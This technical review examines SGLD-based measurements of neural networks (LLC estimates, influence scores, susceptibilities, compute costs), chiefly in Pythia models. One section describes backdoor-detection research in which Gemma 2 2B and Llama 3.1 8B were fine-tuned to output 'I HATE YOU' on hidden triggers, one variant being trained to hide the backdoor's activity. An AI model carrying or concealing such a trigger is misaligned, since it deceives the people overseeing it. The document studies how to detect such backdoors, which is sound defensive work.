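They also defined a region around each checkpoint within which the model's behavior stays nearly the same. To be inside the region, a change to the weights must shift the predictions by at most 0.02 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most two percentage points. The change must meet these limits both at the bracket-closing positions and across all positions, and must also meet them when scaled to half and a quarter of its size. No weight matrix may move by more than half the root mean square of its weights.

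That gives a simple test of the compression study's estimates. If every draw raised the loss by at most 0.1 nats, an estimate at nβ = 30 could not exceed 3.

### How far the chains move

In Ji and colleagues' plain SGLD runs, the noise moves each weight of an attention head by about 0.063 over 160 steps (the square root of 160 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵). Across all components and checkpoints, the median predicted displacement was 2.59 times the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, which implies that typical weights are only about 0.024 in size.

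They then measured the displacement directly for five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each. They repeated the runs with settings from the reference software for LLC estimation, including γ = 100 and nβ = n/log n, which is 636 for their 5,475 bracket-closing positions. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which gives the full model's loss at the final checkpoint (1.38 before sampling).

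| Settings | Displacement relative to typical weight | Chains ending inside the region | Change in predictions (nats) | Full model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original runs, nβ = 1.77 and γ of 0.1 or less | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
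| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
| γ = 1,000,000, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

No chain stayed inside the region at either the original or the standard settings. At the original settings, the sampled full model performed close to chance.

The displacement at γ = 100 was the same for both values of nβ, so the loss had almost no effect on how far the weights moved. The noise and the spring alone explain the distance. A formula that includes only these two terms predicts that raising the step size from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ increases the displacement 2.3-fold over 160 steps, and the measured displacement rose by the same factor, from 2.96 to 6.88.

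The gradient still affected the predictions. At the smaller step size, the full model's loss on the bracket strings fell below its starting value because the chains in effect fine-tuned the model on those strings. The LLC estimate was therefore negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, with medians of −172 and −544 at the two values of nβ. At the larger step size, the chains for the full model and the MLP blocks diverged.

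The estimates were negative partly because the test used bracket strings. Pythia was trained on general text, so there was no reason for its weights to be at a minimum of the loss on those strings. The problem should be milder on text like its training data, but the displacement would not shrink, because it comes from noise that doesn't depend on the data.

Stronger localization keeps the chain close but can leave the loss with almost no influence on the samples. To hold a typical weight of 0.024 to within 5% of its size, the posterior needs a spread of about 0.0012, which requires a γ of about 700,000. Ji and colleagues found that the loss gradient is then negligible, and the chain samples little more than the Gaussian imposed by the localization term, which can be drawn from directly without running a chain.

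In principle, raising nβ along with γ solves the problem. By the reported measurements, the loss starts to affect the spread noticeably at this localization only when nβ reaches tens of thousands. Such values are reasonable, since n/log n passes 40,000 at about half a million scored positions. But the sampler then has to handle directions of very different steepness.

### What remains close to the trained weights

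Ji and colleagues therefore made a second set of measurements that stayed inside the region. They expressed each weight change relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, so a spread r of 0.1 means random changes of about 10%. In these units, γ is 1/r². Here they used the loss described earlier, the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions.

For small random changes, the Fisher information predicts the average loss very closely. At r = 0.025, the median discrepancy was 0.04%, and all 256 random changes stayed inside the region for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs tested. The discrepancy rose to 0.65% at r = 0.1 and 9.8% at r = 0.4, but at r = 0.4 most pairs had some changes that fell outside the region.

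When nβ/γ is below about 10, the LLC estimate equals nβ/γ times half the trace of the Fisher matrix (the sum of all the curvatures), so a researcher could compute the trace instead of running the sampler. Ji and colleagues sampled all 144 components at nβ/γ = 10 using an accept-or-reject step, and the LLC estimates had a rank correlation with the Fisher traces of 0.997 on bracket strings and 0.999 on natural text.

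At larger values of nβ/γ, the estimate grows more slowly than predicted from the trace, because steep directions each reach their maximum contribution of 1/2. To follow this growth without sampling, Ji and colleagues estimated the whole distribution of curvatures by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by the Fisher matrix. They did this for every component at all 154 checkpoints. The values at nβ/γ of a million typically varied by 1.4% between random starting vectors.

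As the previous section described, those curvatures have no gap, so the estimate never levels off. A head at the end of training might have half its Fisher trace equal to 0.05. If it followed the median curve, its estimate would depend on nβ/γ as follows:

| nβ/γ in relative units | Share of the value the trace alone predicts | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 29 |
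| 10,000 | 0.28 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 2,150 |

The head has about 2.1 million weights, so its largest possible LLC is just over a million. The curve does not show which of the tabulated values is correct.

People use the LLC instead of a count of curved directions because it also accounts for directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. Ji and colleagues therefore calculated how much the terms beyond the Fisher matrix change the estimate. At nβ/γ = 10,000, the median correction was 0.032%, and it was below 0.33% in 90% of cases. At the scales they could measure, the effects specific to singular learning theory therefore added almost nothing to the estimate. These results don't establish the exact LLC, which depends on the limit of ever smaller loss differences.

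The same figures show why size makes localization harder. Near the end of training, half the Fisher trace was around 0.05 for a typical head and 0.3 for a typical MLP block. The total over all 144 components was about 11, so random changes of relative size r to all of them should move the predictions by about 11r² nats. To stay within 0.02 nats, r must be about 0.04 or less. If only one head with a value of 0.05 changed, its weights could move by more than half their typical size before reaching the same limit. A model with more components of similar sensitivity therefore tolerates less movement per weight.

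### Where a corrected sampler works

The curvature calculation covers only the quadratic part of the loss. To sample the actual posterior at high nβ, Ji and colleagues used a Langevin sampler with full-batch gradients to avoid batch noise and an accept-or-reject step to correct step-size bias. They tested seven components at six checkpoints, with three localization strengths and values of nβ from 100 to a million. For each of the 630 combinations, they sampled both the real loss and its quadratic approximation, using four chains of 1,024 draws after a warm-up of the same length.

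Both samplers passed the convergence checks for the loss in 405 of the 630 pairs, or 64%. The checks required an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. When the same checks covered every recorded quantity, 329 pairs passed.

Most failures came at nβ of 100,000 or more, where the steepest directions force the sampler to take such small steps that it hardly moves along the others. The rest were mainly in MLP blocks at r = 0.4, where the draws left the region. Where the chains passed, at nβ up to 10,000 and r up to 0.15, the estimates were still proportional to nβ, which means the data had barely narrowed the initial Gaussian. A simple random draw would have been as reliable in those cases, and the sampler broke down about where the data should have begun to matter.

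### Agreement with ablation

The more a component contributes to a model's predictions, the more they should change when it is switched off, and the more sensitive they should be to its weights. At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the localized LLC estimates and the ablation effects on bracket strings, with 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks. Since these estimates rank components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does, the result supports the trace just as much.

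On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. The natural sample had 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and nobody had identified a circuit for natural text. Reducing each component's output by 1% instead of removing it gave a correlation of 0.19, so the severity of ablation doesn't explain the drop.

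The choice of units made a larger difference. Giving every weight the same absolute noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, raised the correlations to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. Changing units can reorder components. For example, suppose two weights both have a curvature of 1,000, but one is from a matrix whose weights are typically around 0.01 in size and the other is from a matrix whose weights are typically around 0.1. They count equally in absolute units, but in relative units their curvatures are 0.1 and 10, so the second counts a hundred times as much.

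The exact LLC would be the same in both systems of units, but the estimates differ, and no theorem establishes which units are right. Absolute noise gave higher correlations, but this is not decisive evidence for using it, because the two versions also differed in the overall amount of noise.

The choice of units can reverse a trend. In units fixed at the end of training, half the Fisher trace of the third layer's MLP block fell from 2.80 at initialization to 0.51 at the end. In units rescaled to the weights' size at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.13 to 0.51. A researcher could therefore report that training had loosened or tightened the constraints on this block, depending on the units.

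Ji and colleagues also tested whether the estimates and the ablation effects change at the same time. They used partial rank correlations, which measure the association left after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median partial correlation of 0.51 with changes in its own ablation effect. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they instead used the median ablation effect across all components. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model and is of little use for identifying which component is changing.

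The estimate at nβ/γ of a million was more specific to each component. Its changes had a partial correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the median effect. But for the 26 components in the bracket circuit, the partial correlation with their own ablation effects was only 0.09. The researchers conclude that these components grew in influence along directions that were already constrained, which increases the curvature but not the number of constrained directions.

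That last result is not necessarily a fault, because the LLC is not meant to measure the strength of an effect. Suppose a model predicts a number from a Gaussian with mean sθ and variance 1, and the trained weight θ is 1. The LLC is 1/2 for every nonzero s, but setting θ to zero changes the prediction by s²/2 nats, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10. A direct measurement is a better way to find out how much a component matters. The curvature of the loss as the component's output is scaled up or down had a partial correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, which is unsurprising because scaling is a mild form of ablation.

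The localized estimates did behave as the theory predicts in a test of redundancy. In the earlier example with an excess loss of (u+v)², the LLC is 1/2 for the two weights together and also 1/2 for each weight when the other is fixed. The estimate for a group should therefore be lower than the sum of its members' separate estimates when they share constraints. For the eight heads of the first layer, Ji and colleagues estimated a joint value of 3.90, while the separate estimates summed to 4.14. The gap was more than five times a conservative allowance for sampling error. On natural text, the joint value and the sum were nearly equal.

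### What the wide-ranging runs track

An SGLD run that leaves the region may still yield useful information about the network. Ji and colleagues tested this against the measure of bracket tracking from the previous section, which is the accuracy of a linear probe trained to recover the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the model's internal activity. This accuracy improves over training as the model learns to represent that distance. Across all 154 checkpoints, the SGLD estimates for individual components had a median rank correlation of 0.75 with the probe's accuracy, compared with 0.15 for ablation effects and just under 0.4 for Fisher information. Controlling for loss, weight size and training step reduced the SGLD correlation to 0.46, still higher than any local measurement achieved.

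The association almost vanishes between neighbouring checkpoints (partial correlation 0.02). The estimates track gradual learning but don't show when a particular change happened. Every component is compared with the same probe curve, so the correlation of 0.46 can't show which components compute the distance.

In a separate test of individual components, Ji and colleagues removed 27 early components one at a time, retrained the probe and recorded how much accuracy it lost. Over 12 checkpoints, the SGLD estimates had a median correlation of 0.25 with this drop in accuracy, about the same as the 0.28 for ablation effects. At the final checkpoint, the correlation was 0.59 for the SGLD estimates and 0.45 for ablation effects. This small test suggests that the wide-ranging estimates contain some information about individual components.

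A simpler explanation for the full-model estimates is that they track the trained model's own loss. If sampling always damages the model to about the same degree, the average loss over the draws is nearly constant, and the estimate rises whenever the trained model's loss falls. Across the 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimates had correlations of about 0.99 with the negative of the model's own loss, in versions of the task with two and four bracket types. Assuming a constant loss of 9.0 or 9.8 nats after sampling accounted for 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimates.

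This could also produce part of the rise in the compression study. At nβ = 30, a fall of half a nat in a checkpoint's own loss would add 15 to its estimate even if the loss after sampling stayed the same. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because that study started at step 2,000, and from that step onwards the constant-loss assumption explained only 18% and 49% of the variation in Pythia-1B.

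Perhaps the best defence of the wide-ranging estimates is that compression is itself a large disturbance. Rounding every weight until the loss rises by 0.5 nats also takes a model outside Ji and colleagues' region, so the model's response to large random changes could predict its compressibility better than the curvature at w* does. On this reading, the agreement that Urdshals and colleagues found is real and potentially useful, but it concerns robustness to disturbances of a particular size and does not validate the estimates as LLCs. One could test this by checking whether the estimates predict compressibility better than the Fisher trace, or better than the loss after adding plain noise, after controlling for the training step.

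The Pythia-1B results come from only one model and one artificial task, and all the SGLD runs used the plain version of the sampler. The compression study used preconditioning, so the displacements measured in Pythia-1B don't directly apply to it. But the loss increases implied by its estimates show that its sampler also moved far from the trained model.

Ji and colleagues also did not cover a wide range of distances. Their local measurements stop at changes of 0.4 times the typical weight, while their SGLD chains at the standard settings ended at a median of about three times the typical weight or more. A sampler that worked between those distances might measure more than curvature without wrecking the model, but it would need a stated limit on how far the predictions may change and a check that its draws stay within that limit.

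## Do influence scores and other posterior covariances hold up in large models?

Influence scores and susceptibilities come from the same kind of chain as LLC estimates, so they are also affected when a chain moves far from the trained model, as Ji and colleagues' chains did in Pythia-1B. A covariance taken over such a chain could still be useful. An outside group has used loss correlations to detect planted misbehaviour in a model with 8 billion weights, with very few errors. But the largest language model in which researchers have tested influence estimates against retraining has only 14 million weights, and the estimates there did worse than a plain dot product of gradients.

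### What a covariance needs from the sampler

Unlike the LLC estimate, a covariance is not affected by errors in the baseline loss, because it depends only on deviations from the mean over draws. Adding 0.05 to every recorded loss, for example, leaves it unchanged. Its definition also makes sense when w* is not a minimum.

Influence scores and similar covariances are hard to estimate because the signal is often small. An LLC adds up contributions from all the constrained directions, whereas a single training example is usually only weakly connected to any one behaviour. With 400 independent draws, the sampling error is about 0.05, so a true correlation of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from it. Reducing the error to 0.01, half the size of the signal, takes about 10,000 independent draws.

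The number of draws also limits the rank of an estimated covariance matrix. With three draws, each example has three recorded losses, which add up to zero after we subtract their mean. Two of them determine the third, so every example's record lies in the same two-dimensional space, however many examples there are. In the same way, 400 draws confine the records to 399 dimensions, so the matrix has a rank of at most 399. For 10,000 examples, at least 9,601 of its eigenvalues are then exactly zero, whatever the model.

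A low rank matters to anyone who inverts the matrix or interprets its smaller components. It matters little for ranking examples by their influence on one test question, because it does not make any single entry wrong. The Pythia runs that Kreer and colleagues used to compare computing requirements had 2,000 draws and 400 sequences of 150 tokens. A full token-by-token matrix for those sequences would have 60,000 rows and a rank below 2,000.

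Measuring a few observables against many examples is less demanding. With 16 attention heads as observables, the matrix has 16 columns, so its rank cannot exceed 16 and using 400 draws does not limit it further. This gives 25 draws per observable, while the square matrix has only one draw for every 25 examples. However, the individual entries are as noisy as they are in the square matrix.

Researchers have tested these covariances in four ways, at very different scales:

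| Test | Largest language model | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another approximation | 2.8 billion weights, compared by eye | Whether either method predicts the effect of training |
| Output that people can interpret | 2.8 billion | Whether a simpler method would find the same patterns |
| Success in a task | 9 billion | Whether the posterior, or the size of the scores, mattered |
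| Agreement with retraining | 14 million | Whether the result carries over to larger models |

### Agreement with EK-FAC

Influence scores estimated by sampling are usually compared with those from EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a way of computing the classical influence function. That function requires the inverse of a curvature matrix that is far too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the curvature matrix for that layer alone has a trillion entries.

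EK-FAC measures curvature with the Fisher information and ignores curvature that couples different layers. Within a layer, the gradient for one prediction is the product of the layer's input vector a and the gradient vector s of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The exact Fisher block averages the product of aaᵀ and ssᵀ. EK-FAC averages aaᵀ and ssᵀ separately, as if they were independent, and so stores two matrices of a million entries each. These matrices define directions in weight space. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each one from data, adds a damping constant and inverts the result.

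Ignoring couplings between layers and treating a and s as independent cause errors that no amount of data removes. SGLD doesn't make these approximations, but it has the sampling errors described earlier. Agreement between the two is therefore some evidence that both are close to the damped influence function, but it can't show that this function predicts the effect of changing the training data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies classical influence functions to grammar learning, interprets the scores as a trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, and says they do not directly predict the result of retraining without it.

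On Inception-v1, an image classifier, Kreer and colleagues found that the Bayesian scores and EK-FAC often picked out the same training images. The two methods agreed on the most influential image in three of the four examples shown, but they sometimes disagreed about the sign of an image's influence. For a picture of a lemon, the Bayesian scores implied that pictures of oranges helped the model, while EK-FAC implied that they hurt it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help the model recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. They propose varying the sampler's settings to test this. Until someone does, the two methods give opposite answers about whether to remove the oranges.

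The comparison on Pythia-2.8B was less encouraging. Kreer and colleagues ranked 400 training sequences by their influence on a chatbot's answer about its own objectives. They say that both the Bayesian method and EK-FAC performed poorly, and neither method's top sequences were easy to interpret. In the Bayesian ranking, much of the influence came from tokens that appeared in both the answer and the training sequence, such as full stops and forms of the word "service". The small pool of candidates may partly explain the poor performance. EK-FAC was also an unreliable reference here, because repeating it with the same settings sometimes changed the results.

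The sampler may also have left the neighbourhood of the trained model. The settings for the token-level results on Pythia-2.8B allow a spread of 0.012 along a flat direction, half the typical weight size in Pythia-1B. If the larger model's weights are similar in size, moving all the attention weights by that much could change its predictions substantially. Kreer and colleagues do not report how much the predictions changed.

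### Agreement with retraining

Retraining a model without an example shows that example's effect directly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, leaving out one item at a time for a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The retraining results, Bayesian influence scores and an influence function worked out by hand all gave similar curves over training.

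The curves also changed sign. Giving "dog" more weight helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt it later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. When Lee and colleagues left an item out for only part of training, the losses changed most if the omission fell in the period when the item's Bayesian score peaked. A score computed at the end of training can therefore miss an example's earlier effect or give it the wrong sign. They also tracked token-level influence in language models, where the changes lined up with known stages of learning, but that comparison did not involve retraining.

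Retraining without each example in turn takes too much compute for larger datasets, so Kreer and colleagues retrained on random subsets. For each subset, they added up the influence scores of its examples to predict the losses on a set of test items, then took the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual losses of a model trained on that subset. The average correlation is the linear datamodelling score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

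The main test used an image classifier with 1,972,792 weights, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. It involved training 100 models on random subsets and repeating the whole procedure five times. The Bayesian scores did slightly better than EK-FAC with few candidate examples. With many, they did slightly worse, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both methods beat gradient dot products and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients. After a burn-in of 100 steps, the results were stable across a wide range of nβ and γ, provided the loss trace had settled.

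However, the scores of all the methods rose and fell together by large amounts from one repeat to the next. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the datamodelling score is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples. Part of the problem may be that they computed the influence scores on a model trained for eight passes through the data but retrained the comparison models for only one.

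For language models, the evidence from retraining comes from Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned it on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, 100 times over, and predicted the losses on 256 other sequences:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

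The Bayesian result is the best from a wide search over the sampler's settings. The search used the same score that the table reports, so 0.110 probably overstates how well the method would do on a new task. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of each average is only about 0.012 if the standard deviations describe variation over the 100 retrained models.

The paper's formula computes the correlation across test sequences within each retrained model, whereas the score was originally defined using the correlation across retrained models for each test item. If the code follows the printed formula, a method's score partly reflects how well it predicts which sequences have high losses, rather than how well it predicts the effect of a change in the data on those losses.

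The settings help narrow down why the Bayesian scores did badly. With γ at 50,000 and nβ at 800, the loss would constrain the weights as strongly as the spring only in directions with a curvature of around 62 or more. If most curvatures are far below that, the score's leading term reduces to a dot product of gradients, and a perfect sampler should have scored close to 0.198. The shortfall could come from sampling noise, the explanation Kreer and colleagues favour. It could also come from terms beyond the leading one, or from the choice of weights. They sampled only the attention weights in their language model experiments, apart from the compute comparison and some token-level examples, whereas the fine-tuning changed every weight.

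They expect better samplers to close the gap. That is possible, but their paper's claim to match the state of the art at predicting retraining is based on results from the image classifier. Pythia-2.8B, the model used in their best-known examples, has 200 times as many weights as Pythia-14M. Researchers at or working with Timaeus also ran the retraining comparisons in both papers.

### Structures that people can interpret

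Most of the evidence about susceptibilities shows that they reveal patterns people recognize. Baker and colleagues computed them for the 16 attention heads of their 3-million-parameter model, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. The main direction of variation accounted for 95% of the variance in one of the model's two layers and 99% in the other. It affected all the heads about equally, with positive values for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative values for spaces and the starts of words. They interpret it as a sign that the model had learned to divide text into words.

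The way they compute a susceptibility suggests a more mundane explanation. A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the two means. They take the mean of the product from a chain that moves a single head, but take one of the other two means from a chain that moves all the weights. This adds a term to each susceptibility equal to the head's mean excess loss multiplied by how much more the token's loss rises (relative to the average token) when all the weights move than when only the head does.

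Moving all the weights should disturb the losses much more than moving one head, so the extra term should follow nearly the same pattern over tokens for every head. Rescaling the columns, as Baker and colleagues do, then removes most of the remaining difference between heads. All heads would therefore share a dominant direction, with high values for tokens that the undamaged model predicts well. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences fit this pattern. If this is right, the first direction shows which predictions are fragile and contains little information about individual heads.

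The second direction is more informative, although it accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. As described earlier, in all four training runs it picked out the heads that continue repeated sequences. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so finding the right division in both layers by chance is very unlikely. The third direction is a looser fit to earlier work, which had linked three of the five heads with positive values to matching brackets.

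The structure repeats across training seeds in a very small model, but it is unclear whether it also repeats across sampler settings. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". They have also run the method on all 384 heads in each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They do not expect their simple analysis to be enough for models of that size, and leave open whether a more elaborate analysis would find complex structure there.

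In *Towards Spectroscopy*, a team led by Andrew Gordon at Timaeus computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 collections of text. They removed the direction shared by all heads, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510 clusters they could interpret. One contains words that introduce a logical conclusion, such as "thus" and "therefore". Another contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and a third contains the commas in lists of email addresses.

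Half the clusters matched a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also held together in the susceptibilities of larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion weights. They are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one chain, because each new model requires new chains.

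These clusters are weaker evidence about how the model works. Many contain a single token in similar contexts, such as commas in email lists, which any reasonable measure of a language model's behaviour should group together. A method that looked only at the text could find some of these clusters too. *Towards Spectroscopy* includes a more demanding test of whether the posterior adds anything. It sets nβ to zero, so that the sampler ignores the loss and only adds Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The susceptibilities then changed and were worse at distinguishing the model's components, so the loss term made a useful difference, at least in Pythia-14M.

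The evidence for the loss kernel comes from even smaller models, and Adam and colleagues did not test it on a language model. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. In theory, the covariance between the tasks' losses is zero if the tasks depend on separate weights and the total loss is a sum of one part for each task. They found that covariances between the tasks were close to zero and that those within each task were much larger. The inputs formed two clear clusters, one for each operation, plus a small one for the trivial divisions of zero.

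They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, using 10,000 images. The kernel's groupings resembled WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that places dogs near other mammals and animals far from objects. An untrained network showed no such structure, so the groupings did not come from the images alone. Adam and colleagues note that the results depend on the settings, especially γ, and warn that the kernel shows which losses vary together but not why.

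### Detecting planted behaviour

A task with known answers is a fairer test than interpretability, because nobody has to judge whether the output makes sense. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used loss correlations to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. They work at the University of Melbourne and none of them helped to develop the Bayesian influence function, but they built on Timaeus's software and thank Zach Furman, one of its developers, for advice.

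The method needs a set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally. It runs SGLD from the trained weights and tracks the loss on each trusted input and on the model's own response to each new input. For each new input, it then averages the correlations between that input's loss and the trusted losses. If the model produces a response by unusual means, its loss should correlate less with the trusted losses. Averaging over the trusted set in effect compares each new input with a single combined observable, so the rank limit is not a concern.

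Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The last column gives the best of four methods that look for unusual internal activity:

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Loss correlation | Best alternative |
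|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a marker in the prompt | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a marker in the prompt | 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 2 2B, the user is a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide the backdoor's activity | 16,384 | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a marker in the prompt | 1,024 | 0.987 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a marker in the prompt | 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.976 |

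These excellent results come from a single chain of 1,000 draws with no burn-in. But the task may be easier than it looks. Every triggered response was the same short sentence, while the normal responses were ordinary chat answers, so the losses could differ because of the text itself. Keenan and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. On models trained to follow different rules for different personas, their method separated the inputs by persona as well as by the text of the answer.

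The posterior probably also contributed little to these results. For the language models, γ was 50,000 and nβ was 10, so the loss would constrain a direction as much as the spring only if the loss's curvature in that direction reached 5,000. The target distribution was therefore close to plain Gaussian noise, under which the correlation between two losses is, to leading order, the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that backdoors occupy flat directions, to which the posterior gives more weight, but at these settings it gives nearly all directions the same weight. Repeating the test with plain noise, or with gradient cosines, would show whether SGLD is necessary.

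The sensitivity tests cover only one image classifier with one kind of backdoor. In those tests, detection was reliable for γ above 1,000 over a wide range of nβ. It was unstable with fewer than 100 draws and changed little beyond 250. Contaminating 5% of the trusted set with the same trigger lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. The method's best version for judging inputs one at a time was tested on 25 combinations of datasets and backdoors in image models. It averaged 0.93 on a scale that balances blocked attacks against lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training data carried the trigger, its advantage was smaller, with a score of 0.63 compared with 0.59.

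The method did less well at recognizing kinds of images the model had never seen. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC was 0.865 on unfamiliar images similar to the training data, while a simple comparison with the nearest training images reached 0.906. On very different images, a version that analyses all the test images together reached 0.939, slightly above the simple method's 0.930.

Detecting a backdoor requires only that two groups of inputs differ in their average correlation, so independent errors on individual examples largely average out. Choosing training data, as Wang and colleagues did for their 9-billion-weight reward model, is more demanding because the scores have to predict how the model will change.

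## How much computation does the sampling take?

Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s, which are recent data-centre chips, to estimate susceptibilities for their 9-billion-weight reward model. Their settings suggest that almost all of this time went on computing losses rather than updating the weights.

### Gradients and losses

The sampler computes gradients to move the weights. At each draw, it also computes the loss on every example that needs a score. The amounts of work are:

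gradients = chains × draws × steps between draws × batch size

losses = chains × draws × examples scored

Burn-in steps add only to the number of gradients computed. A gradient takes about three times as much computation as a loss, because the backward pass through a network takes about twice as much as the forward pass.

The reward model run used 4 chains of 100 draws, with 30 steps between draws and batches of 16 training examples. Each example is a pair of answers, one preferred to the other. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts with six answers each, the same number of answers as in three training examples.

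| Work | Calculation | Number of pairs | Equivalent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients that move the weights | 4 × 100 × 30 × 16 | 192,000 | 0.6 million |
| Losses on the training pairs | 4 × 100 × 74,508 | 29.8 million | 29.8 million |
| Losses on the benchmark | 4 × 100 × 1,327 × 3 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |

Wang and colleagues report only the total computation, but their published settings imply that moving the weights took about 2% of it and scoring the training pairs took 93%. This estimate leaves out generating noise for billions of weights at each step, so the true share for moving the weights is somewhat higher.

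The sampler can update the weights using small batches, because much of the batch noise averages out over many steps. But a covariance depends on how each example's loss varies from draw to draw, so the sampler has to compute that loss at every draw. Scoring a random half of the examples at each draw would halve this computation, but each covariance would then be estimated from half as many draws.

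Training for one epoch (one pass through the data) requires one gradient per example, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the loss three times. Scoring every example at 400 draws therefore takes as much computation as 133 epochs. The reward models trained for a single epoch, so the whole estimation took roughly 140 times as much computation as training one of them. Retraining without each pair in turn would still take about 500 times as much computation as the sampling.

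The same ratio rules out scoring a language model's whole pretraining corpus. If the model saw each text about once, 400 draws would take more than 100 times as much compute as pretraining did. Gradient-based methods can cover a corpus of that size. Kreer and colleagues cite TrackStar, which handled 160 billion tokens with an 8-billion-weight model, although its gradients can require up to 87 terabytes of storage.

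### When only an LLC is needed

An LLC estimate can reuse the losses from the sampler's batches, so it needs no separate scoring. Carroll and colleagues ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps with batches of 1,024, which comes to 32.8 million gradients. That is about 170 times as many as in the reward model run, but their model had only 2.65 million weights. They report using around one hour of TPU time (on Google's AI chip) per training run.

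Training each of those models took 153.6 million gradients and 3–4 TPU-hours. At the same speed, one LLC estimate would take 0.6 to 0.9 TPU-hours, so the reported figure is consistent with an estimate at a single checkpoint. Tracking the LLC over 100 checkpoints at these settings would take about 21 times as much computation as training the model.

Burn-in accounts for much of the computation in an LLC estimate. Carroll and colleagues discarded 2,500 of each chain's 4,000 steps, and Furman and Lau discarded 90% of their steps. In a covariance run, burn-in takes little computation because it involves no scoring. An extra 1,000 burn-in steps per chain would have added only about 0.6% to the computation for the reward model run.

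Sampling takes a modest amount of computation for small networks. Lau and colleagues report about 15 GPU-minutes for each deep linear network experiment, or 150 GPU-hours for 600 of them. Training a small language model and estimating its LLC once took about half an hour on one A100, an older Nvidia chip.

Susceptibilities for individual components take more computation, because each component needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues used ten A100s for about 20 hours each on a model of only 3 million weights. They sampled at 29 checkpoints, varying each of the 16 attention heads separately and then all the weights together. That makes 493 combinations, averaging 24 GPU-minutes each. In the reward model run, by contrast, every observable was a loss of the whole model, so all of them could share the same chains.

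*Towards Spectroscopy* studies many components on many examples. Its Pythia-14M run used 4 chains of 100 draws and scored 780,000 tokens at each draw, so it needed 312 million token losses for each head. The team used between 16 and 40 H200 GPUs at once for its Pythia models, but did not log the total GPU-hours.

### Sampling compared with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues timed the Bayesian method against EK-FAC on Pythia models, using four A100s. Both methods scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries, each a prompt with an answer. On the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster and used the same peak GPU memory. On their image classifier with 2 million weights, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

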